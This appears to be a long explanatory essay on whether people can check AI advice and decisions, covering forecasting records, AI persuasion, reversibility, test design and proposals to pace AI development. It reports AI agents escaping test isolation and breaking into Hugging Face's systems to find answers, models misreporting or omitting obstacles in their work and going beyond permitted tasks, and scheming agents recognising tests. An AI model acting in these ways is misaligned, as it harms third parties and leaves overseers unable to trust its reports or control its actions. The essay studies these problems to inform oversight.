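Her staff can check much of this. They can count the companies, open the memo's sources and redo its sums. They can look for contradictions, such as predicting that companies will move abroad while still including their licence fees in the budget. They can also ask the AI the same question as if the minister opposed licensing. If it then advises against licensing, it was probably following her opinion the first time.

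People can't check the estimate that licensing would cut the risk of an accident from 10% to 6%, and the recommendation depends on it. The scheme would cost $400 million over ten years. If it cut the risk by four percentage points, it would be worth the cost as long as an accident would do more than $10 billion of damage. If it cut the risk by only half a point, the accident would have to do more than $80 billion of damage.

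Waiting won't settle the matter either. If the memo is right, licensing models raises the country's chance of getting through the decade without an accident from 90% to 94%. Ten years without an accident would therefore be almost no evidence that licensing had worked, and by then it would be too late to reverse some choices.

The memo may also leave something out, such as the risk that licensing protects the twelve companies from new competitors. A team can look for omissions with a "premortem", in which members imagine that the plan has failed badly and each take two minutes to write down why. This is good at drawing out doubts that people were keeping to themselves, but it can't produce an objection that nobody on the team can think of.

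Weighing the outcomes is the minister's own job. She can ask the AI to state how much weight it gives an accident compared with a lost start-up, change those weights, and see whether the recommendation changes. But the AI also made value judgments when it chose which harms to measure and which policies to compare, and those are much harder to see.

### When expert judgment deserves trust

The minister might trust the adviser's judgment anyway, as doctors trust an experienced nurse. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when such trust makes sense. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in human judgment, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts who judge well. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on most points.

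"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats skilled intuition as the recognition of familiar patterns. An expert can develop it only in an environment with reliable patterns, and only through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how.

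Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's research, in which experienced specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. The specialists' confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy, because people tend to feel sure when their evidence is consistent, even if it is thin and repetitive. Skill in one task may not extend to a similar one. For example, auditors who are good at judging what customers owe a company may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

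Judging a licensing scheme for frontier models is more like political forecasting than nursing, because nobody has watched a hundred such schemes succeed or fail. An AI has read far more history than any person, but that doesn't make history more regular. Simple algorithms often beat people where patterns are weak, largely because they apply the same rule every time. But building one requires many similar cases with measurable outcomes, such as past loans, and there are none for licensing frontier models.

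AI might still find patterns that people have missed. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the chance that AI forecasters will far surpass the best humans at about 70%. Even if they do, a government would need some way to tell that its AI adviser had this skill.

### Seventy-five years of decisions

The obvious way to check an AI adviser is to look at its record. Suppose an adviser is right on 60% of major decisions, and people can always tell afterwards whether it was right. They want a test that this adviser has an 80% chance of passing, and that an adviser no better than a coin toss has at most a 5% chance of passing.

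People would need about 150 independent decisions to distinguish an adviser that is right 60% of the time from a coin flip. The adviser would average 90 correct answers and the coin about 75. The adviser would get at least 85 right about four times in five, while the coin would do so roughly one time in twenty. A government that makes two major decisions a year would need 75 years to run the test.

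Ten years would provide only 20 decisions. The adviser would typically have got 12 right, and guessing by coin flip would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. An outstanding adviser, right 90% of the time, would show its quality after about eight decisions, or four years. But developers replace their models within months, so even a four-year record would mostly come from earlier models.

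These figures are optimistic because they hold only if somebody can score each decision, which the minister can't do for licensing even after ten years. They also require the decisions to be independent, but one mistaken belief could spoil several related decisions.

### What a forecasting record can show

Forecasts provide a record much faster, since an AI can answer hundreds of questions about the next few months. People can then check its calibration, meaning whether events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But someone who forecasts the average chance of rain every day can be well calibrated without helping anyone decide when to take an umbrella, so scoring rules also reward forecasters for being confident and right. A common rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and lower scores are better. If an event happens, an 80% forecast scores 0.04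 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

AI forecasters have improved very quickly. Professionals at the forecasting platform Metaculus outscored the bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead but projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported a virtual tie between AI and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In September, AIs came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

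Some forecasters dispute the tie. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AIs keep improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the reputation of superforecasters, but the objection is reasonable. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that on questions taken from prediction markets, no human or AI forecaster on the benchmark reliably beat the market price supplied with the question. The tie may therefore partly reflect both sides staying close to that price. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens the tournament wins to exhibition results but accepts that AI is now close to human performance.

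A bigger problem for the minister is that these tests mostly cover forecasts of what will happen, and she needs to know what licensing would change. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another happens. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead her. If governments tend to adopt licensing after a scare, accidents may be more common in countries with licences even though the licences prevent some. Researchers are studying such causal questions in a strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, but the minister can't do that with a country.

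Forecasters also have a poor record on AI itself. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced its proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. One surprise is weak evidence, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2021–2023 experiment in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. An adviser with an excellent record on elections and oil prices could therefore still misjudge how quickly the models that the minister wants to license will improve.

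### When the adviser is good at persuading

Suppose a minister questions an AI about its advice for an hour and is convinced. Her approval is evidence that the advice is good only if bad advice would have been less likely to convince her.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that people can check AI advice on strategy, policy and research direction. In the first experiment, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included world champions, had chosen the topics and had prepared for about eight hours. In a later experiment about giving to Save the Children, AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers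 did.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It replied almost instantly with an average of about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

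Suppose half of an adviser's recommendations are good, and the minister approves 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Two thirds of what she approves is good. Now suppose a more persuasive adviser, half of whose recommendations are also good, gets her to approve 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. Only 51% of what she approves is then good, barely better than the 50% she would get by approving everything.

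Ministers are better protected than the participants, who were online volunteers talking to a stranger for about 14 minutes with no staff to check the facts. The AI was also told to persuade them, and an AI told to inform might change people's views less. But training on human approval could teach an AI adviser to be persuasive even if nobody asks it to be.

A government could require short written advice and have staff check it before the minister sees it. Delay might also help, since the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. But few ministers can wait that long, and the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater.

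### Choosing what to research

Research offers better feedback than national policy, because researchers make many small choices and often see the results within days. Anthropic used such choices to compare its models' judgment with its researchers'. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

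These figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen poorly. In a control set of 127 moments when the human's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model that won 64% of the time when people chose poorly and 20% when they chose well would win more than half of all comparisons only if people chose poorly more than two thirds of the time.

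The control set suggests that the judge wasn't simply favouring AI answers. But the judge could see only the results of the human's choice and had to guess what the model's choice would have led to. The minister faces the same difficulty with licensing, on a much larger scale.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested larger choices. They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

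The agents did all the engineering without help but showed poor judgment about the research. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second system, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

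Two papers are a small sample, and more capable models have appeared since. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the trial shows that people can judge a research direction well when they have already spent months on the same question. Reviewers without that experience are much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a major AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

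A company that wants AI to choose its research directions can't first spend months exploring each one. In both of these studies, people had also chosen the problem. Bowkis and colleagues class steering a body of research as a hard-to-supervise task, since someone has to judge which directions deserve resources and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. If an AI advises against a direction and nobody pursues it, there will be no results to show that the advice was wrong.

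### Advisers that people already trust

Leaders have long acted on expert advice they couldn't verify. A finance minister who can't build an economic model still has to set a budget, so she listens to rival advisers, asks for their reasons and holds them responsible for mistakes. One could argue that AI advice needs no stricter treatment. The human standard isn't very high, since the specialists Tetlock studied predicted political events little better than attentive newspaper readers.

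Consulting rival advisers also works, in part, for checking AI advice. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares political forecasts by AIs from three companies with those of human experts and Metaculus users, and gives the AIs' reasons. Readers can look more closely where the forecasts disagree. Agreement among the AIs is weaker evidence, because rival products may use the same underlying language models. Human experts share blind spots too, as the forecasts of AI progress show, but they have different teachers, careers and employers.

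An adviser's stated reasons are useful when they contain something a person can check, such as a source or a past case. AI advisers can give far more such reasons than people can, and answer far more follow-up questions. But a long list of reasons persuades people even when some of them are false, so a minister might do better to ask for the three that matter most and have her staff check those thoroughly. The reasons human experts give can also be unreliable, because experts often don't know which cues led them to a judgment.

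Accountability is the check on human advisers that carries over least well to AI. A human adviser can lose her job or her reputation, and Kahneman and Klein observe that people in professions with clear feedback and direct consequences for error seem to know the limits of their expertise. A government can sue an AI developer or cancel its contract, which gives the company a reason to be careful, but nobody knows whether that would make the model's advice any more careful.

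AI advisers are easier to test than human ones. As Hindustan Times explains, developers can give an AI forecaster only the information available at some past date and see how it predicts what came next. They can repeat this with different instructions, which is impossible with a person who remembers the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks into such tests, so a good result needs confirmation on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

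People could also keep making the strategic choices themselves. Redwood Research thinks this could work for a time if AI systems were trustworthy in everything else.

The comparison with human advisers also leaves out how many governments might consult the same AI. A human adviser who overlooks the effect of licensing on competition misleads one minister, but a model that overlooks it may mislead forty governments if they all consult it. They might then all adopt the same policy, leaving fewer countries whose different policies could show them what they had missed.

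## What if a decision can be checked only after its consequences?

A minister who regrets requiring licences for AI models can repeal the law, but she can't bring back a company that closed because of it. Most decisions are only partly reversible, and they get harder to reverse as time passes. How reversible a decision is depends on how much of it people can undo, how hard that is, and how much harm happens first.

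An engineer who approves a change to reward code can reverse it in a minute if training hasn't started. Two weeks into training, she can reverse it only by discarding two weeks of computing. If the company has already released the model and trained a successor on its output, she can still correct the code, but nobody knows how to find and remove the effects on the successor.

When people can easily undo a decision, they can try it and stop if it goes badly, which is often far easier than predicting the result. If the damage would be too great or would show too late, they have to act on a prediction. If only an AI can make that prediction and nobody can check it, acting on it is a handoff to the AI.

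### Decisions that are hard to take back

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, lets anyone copy and run it, and can't delete those copies later. When OpenAI postponed such a release in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

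A developer that keeps a model's weights can still switch the model off after giving customers wide access to it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require companies to keep that ability, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But switching a model off doesn't reverse what it has already done, such as leaking a password. A customer that has relied on the model for a few years may also have nobody left who can do the work without it.

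Military decisions can become irreversible within minutes. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm before anyone could confirm that he was right. If Soviet leaders had launched a counterattack, they could not have recalled the missiles after learning of the error.

An organism can go on spreading after people stop releasing it. In 1935 scientists in Queensland released cane toads to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and have since spread across much of northern Australia. By contrast, people who release sterilised insects to suppress a pest can end the experiment by stopping the releases. The design of a release can therefore make it much easier to reverse.

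### What waiting for information is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible decision has an extra disadvantage when better information may arrive later. People who leave a wilderness alone can still build on it later, but if they build and then discover how valuable it was, they can't restore it. Comparing only the average outcomes of building and not building leaves out the value of keeping that choice open.

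Suppose an action gains 100 with probability 0.95 and loses 1,000 otherwise. Acting immediately gains an average of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45. Now suppose people can run a trial first, which reduces the payoff by 10. If the trial reveals the outcome, they can act only when it would be good, and they average 0.95 × 100 − 10, or 85. If the trial reveals nothing and they act anyway, they average 45 − 10, or 35.

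Most real trials fall in between. The table includes a trial that detects half of the bad outcomes in advance and never gives a false alarm. It also shows the results if the chance of a bad outcome is really 10%.

| Choice | Average value if the risk is 5% | Average value if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 45 | −10 |
| Run a trial that reveals the outcome | 85 | 80 |
| Run a trial that detects half of the bad outcomes | 60 | 30 |
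| Run a trial that reveals nothing, then act | 35 | −20 |

If an AI puts the risk at 5% when it is really 10%, its estimate makes acting now look like a good bet when it is a bad one. The same error barely reduces the value of the fully revealing trial, so a good trial makes people less dependent on an estimate they can't check.

Being able to undo the action can be better still. If people could spot the bad outcome and reverse it after losing only 50, acting immediately would be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50, or 92.5.

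### What a clean test record can show

An inspector needs about 30,000 random draws to have a 95% chance of finding a reward-code fault that affects 1 in 10,000 inputs. For the same reason, if an AI agent completes 30,000 trials without failing, its developer can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. In general, if there are no failures in n trials, the developer can rule out failure rates above about 3/n with the same confidence.

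This may not be enough for a system in wide use. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks and does a million tasks a day will fail about 100 times a day. To show with the same confidence that it would average less than one failure a year, the company would need more than a billion trials without a failure.

The trials also have to resemble the situations the agent will face in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers can't put a model in every possible environment. They can't stage an agent's first real opportunity to take control of its developer's computers. They can build a fake one, but the agent may recognise it as fake.

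Suppose a scheming agent recognises 99% of its tests and behaves well in all of those. Only 300 of the 30,000 trials then show how the agent behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and 300 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 1%. The company wouldn't know that it had so little evidence.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how people are testing or scoring them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. But someone making an irreversible decision needs to know how large the risk is, which a comparison between models doesn't show.

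Tests can also become less informative as models improve, because a newer model may recognise an artificial setting that an older one did not. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

### A test that reached another company

Testing a model can do harm before anyone has decided to release it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from July 2026. The company was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. It meant to keep the AI agents off the internet and, in most tests, isolated from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly to look for answers to their tests.

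The tests' difficulty contributed to the problem. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. To find the limit of a model's abilities, testers need some tasks that it can't do. But these agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks when they were stuck.

OpenAI also had useful evidence while it could still have prevented the break-in, but the evidence did not reach the people who could have acted on it. The first unauthorised message between agents dates from 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity later that month. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was, and testing resumed. An alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents' activity, 68 days after the first message and eight days after the agents started running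 commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI could undo only part of what happened. It quarantined the weights of the unreleased model mainly responsible, and Fortune reported that OpenAI later deactivated the model. But some agents had copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and deleting that dataset would not delete any copies people had already downloaded.

The incident was survivable, and OpenAI responded with stronger isolation, more monitoring and delays to some training. If a test of a more dangerous ability went wrong, people might not have the same chance to learn from it. Before running such a test, they have to judge whether they can contain the model, which depends partly on the ability they are trying to measure.

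### A release that OpenAI stopped

Two months later, OpenAI found faults in a model before releasing it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October. In some internal tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking for further instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, and the company shelved it.

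This is a good example of people checking before the consequences occur. They had evidence they could understand, a standard to compare it with, and the power to hold back a product the company wanted to sell. They could decide without knowing why the model misbehaved.

The delay was also short. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1. However, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.1 had a similar fault. The fault may be milder in the new model, but a comparison with GPT-6 can't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1.

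OpenAI could act on these faults because GPT-6.1 showed them during testing. The same procedure would have approved a model that behaved well in every test and badly only after release.

### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts behaving badly, people can correct it before anything irreversibly bad happens. In a high-stakes setting, a single decision or a short run of them can do damage that retraining cannot repair.

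Christiano measures the stakes by multiplying the most harm one decision can do by the number of decisions the system makes before people can retrain it. If an AI agent can refund up to $20 per decision and makes 5,000 decisions before retraining, its mistakes can cost at most $100,000. For an agent that can transfer $1 billion, the stakes are high even if it makes only one decision a week.

If people can score each decision accurately, Christiano expects the total loss from mistakes to grow roughly with the square root of the number of decisions. With 100 times as many decisions, the total loss would be about ten times as large, so the average loss per decision would fall by about 90%. He can't prove this for neural networks but thinks the evidence supports something similar.

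Slow feedback raises the stakes because a system can make more bad decisions before anyone corrects it. If the refund agent's mistakes took 100 times as long to discover, they could cost $10 million before retraining. Advice whose results take years to appear can therefore be high-stakes even if each piece has a small effect.

Human judgment is still necessary when stakes are low, because people can correct only the mistakes they recognise. Christiano imagines a world in which safeguards force every big change to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Even there, conditions could get steadily worse if nobody understood the pieces. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors that human reviewers miss to remain after training. For safety research, it therefore seems too optimistic to think, as one commenter on Christiano's post does, that existing methods have already mostly solved the low-stakes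 problem.

People who can recognise a bad result don't need to approve every decision in advance. They can, for example, let an AI agent issue 5,000 refunds, look at what went wrong, and still have the final say on whether it keeps running.

### Keeping a decision reversible

Releasing a system in stages limits the damage it can do while people learn how it behaves. In September 2026 OpenAI restricted the strongest cybersecurity features of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI released the rest of the model broadly, as it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026).

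If 1,000 early users each give a system 30 tasks, the company gets 30,000 trials from real use, which are likely to be more representative than artificial ones. But a small release won't reveal faults that appear only when millions of people use the system, and a scheming system could behave well until it had wider access. Some decisions also have no safe first stage. If a developer gives a model's weights to ten strangers, any one of them can publish the weights.

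Rollback means returning to an earlier version if the new one goes wrong. It works only if the old version still works and someone notices the problem in time. At Knight Capital, the faulty trading software did its damage within 45 minutes, so a committee that took an hour to approve a rollback would have been too late. OpenAI now wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Those safeguards would have to act without a person's approval, so people would check the rules for stopping an agent instead of deciding each time whether to stop it.

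Companies can also limit how much a system does, for example by capping its spending or the number of copies that run at once. An automatic halt after the first $10 million of losses might have kept Knight Capital's error from ruining the company. Such limits protect people less well when a single permitted action could be disastrous, or when many harmless-looking actions add up to harm.

A company might instead let an AI act freely except when an action is irreversible. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested instructions that tell the model to keep working on reasonable, reversible assumptions but to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. This saves human attention for the decisions that most need it, but the model has to recognise which actions are irreversible. A person who sees only the actions it flags is trusting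 its judgment about the others. Removing the model's permission to take a particular action, such as deleting backups, avoids that problem for that action, but someone has to think of each such action in advance.

Simulation lets people see some of a decision's consequences without suffering them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on a simulated deployment, which uses internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. Past traffic can show how a new model handles familiar requests, but it won't include the new kinds of work that people will give a more capable model. People who simulate a dangerous system also have to keep its actions inside the simulation, which OpenAI failed to do in its July tests.

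### When delay can't be undone

Waiting can also be irreversible. A patient may die during the trial of a drug that would have saved her. The argument for waiting is strongest when people can still act on much the same terms later, but often they can't. In the earlier example, suppose the possible gain falls from 100 to 50 while the trial runs. Even a trial that reveals the outcome is then worth only 0.95 × 50 − 10 = 37.5, less than the 45 from acting immediately.

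Delay can also expose people to a separate danger. Suppose a disaster that would cause a loss of 1,000 has a 1% chance of happening each month, and acting now would prevent it. Waiting four months would carry an expected loss of about 39, which nearly cancels the gain of 40 from the fully revealing trial.

Redwood Research makes a similar argument about AI. While a careful developer waits, a rival may build a dangerous system or terrorists may use AI to make weapons. So the overall risk might sometimes be lower if the careful developer builds a system more capable than it can confidently align. Redwood treats a lead over competitors as limited time. A developer can use that time to make the first handoff to AI systems safer or leave some for those systems to use afterwards, and will probably have to guess how to divide it.

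Anthropic's alignment researchers also think that a company with misaligned AI models would, at best, face "enormous opportunity costs" because it couldn't trust its best tools. At worst, it would trust them and suffer sabotage that it failed to notice or couldn't reverse.

The case against delay is persuasive when people can measure the harm of waiting, as they can when patients die of a disease at a known rate. It is weaker when the harm depends on a forecast of what a rival will do. That forecast may be as hard to check as the claim that a new model is safe, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to exaggerate the harm.

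People can usually end a delay whenever they choose, but they can't recall published weights. If both risks are equally uncertain, this difference favours a short delay that people expect to learn from. A long delay with no plan to learn anything is more like the trial that reveals nothing, since it takes time and leaves people with the same decision.

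## Could AI progress be held to the speed of human review?

Delay helps most when people use the time to check AI work. A company could let its AI systems work at full speed but, as a standing rule, use nothing they produce until a person has reviewed it. This would slow the company a lot, though less than it might expect, because only the review would happen at human speed.

### What the rule would cost

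Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on the work and 20 on reviewing it. If AI does the work ten times as fast and review takes as long as before, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI finished instantly, review would still take 20 days, so the project could never be more than five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 applied the same reasoning to computers with many processors.

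| Speed of the AI's part | Total days | Overall speed-up | Share of the time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 100 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 times as fast | 60 | 1.7 | 33% |
| 10 times as fast | 28 | 3.6 | 71% |
| 100 times as fast | 20.8 | 4.8 | 96% |
| Instant | 20 | 5 | 100% |

Once the AI is fast, the company gains more by speeding up review than by speeding up the AI. Making the AI 100 times as fast instead of 10 times saves about seven days, while halving the review time saves ten. A company that kept to the rule would have good reason to hire reviewers, build them better tools and ask for work that is easy to check.

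The limit would be lower if AI work needed more careful review than human work. If review took 40 days instead of 20, the project could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

A company with no competitors might accept these limits, since it would still move much faster than before. But a rival that skipped review would finish the same project in 8 days instead of 28. In a year, the rival could complete about 45 such projects, one after another, while the company that kept review completed 13. If each project also made the AI faster, the gap would keep growing.

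### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which are oral examinations that auditors working inside a company would hold at short notice. The audits would tie the company's speed to what its staff understand, without setting a speed limit. The team would have to show what it understood when it approved the work, so studying the code the night before shouldn't help.

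The team would need a thorough understanding of the work's design, its behaviour and the process behind it, but only good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results. At least one team member would have to give an adequate answer to each important question.

If the team failed, the company would have to stop releasing any system that depended on the work, even internally, until the team had fixed the failure. A team with a gap in a less important part would pass conditionally, with a deadline for fixing it. After repeated failures, the unit responsible would lose its authority to release anything and would have to roll back the affected releases. The company couldn't gain time by postponing the meeting or appealing, because the restrictions would apply in the meantime.

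Auditors could examine only a small sample of the work. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits are needed for a given chance of finding at least one failure.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, a company would need only 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding a failure. At ninety minutes each, the meetings would take about 26 hours, plus preparation. That is a small burden for a large company, but the audits would miss most of the failures. Out of 1,000 contributions, 250 would fail, and 17 audits would find about four of them. The rest would go ahead unless those four led the company to slow down, so the scheme depends heavily on its penalties.

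Nobody has tried comprehension audits at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot that carries no binding restrictions, and acknowledge that competition could lead companies to weaken the audits over time. The auditors would also need to be independent, which is difficult because few organisations have the expertise and most of them rely on the companies for access.

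### Amodei's plan

Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to give outsiders access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

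His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

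Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises the commitment but writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

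In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for a law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises. Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

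Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify them precisely enough to stop a reluctant company from following the wording while ignoring the purpose.

### A waiting period for new models

Bodkin and colleagues cite a similar proposal by Lifland and colleagues (2026), which combines a mandatory delay before a new model may be used for AI research with caps on the computing power used for research into stronger capabilities. The caps would limit how many experiments a company could run, however quickly its AI systems designed them. The delay would give people time to examine the model first.

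Anthropic has adopted a short version of the lag. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at developing later models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

This sets the company back by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, they do the work of a little over 9 days with the new one, so they lose less than 5 days. A 90-day wait would set them back 30 days. If the new model doubled their speed, the two waits would set them back 7 and 45 days.

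Fourteen days is also short for a human investigation. METR took 11 weeks to assess how AI had changed the pace of Anthropic's research, so its assessment would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. The wait would hold research to the speed of human review only if Anthropic extended it whenever the reviewers hadn't finished.

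### Capability thresholds

In an essay published the same day as Amodei's second, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the two want the test for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They also want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which companies could relax as safety methods improved.

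The proposed measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning before it answers. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. The essay suggests no way to enforce the limits.

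Rules about computing power and waiting periods are easier to enforce than rules requiring people to understand the work. An inspector can see from a data centre's records when a company started using a model, but she must question an engineer to find out whether he understood a change. If governments regulate only what they can easily measure, companies may wait the required number of days and then release work that nobody understands.

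### Why skipping review can pay

Even without a race to build the most powerful AI, a company may profit by using work it hasn't checked. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, automation gets cheaper much faster than human verification does, which divides work into four zones.

| | People can afford to verify the work | People cannot afford to verify the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
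| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The first popular AI products generated chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. As AI agents take on longer tasks, Catalini and colleagues expect more work to fall into the runaway risk zone, where a company can produce the work for almost nothing but can't afford to check whether it is any good.

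An invented example shows why the company might use it anyway. Suppose a piece of work earns $100 and costs $1 to produce with AI and $60 to check. Without a check, it has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm, of which the company would pay $100 and other people $900.

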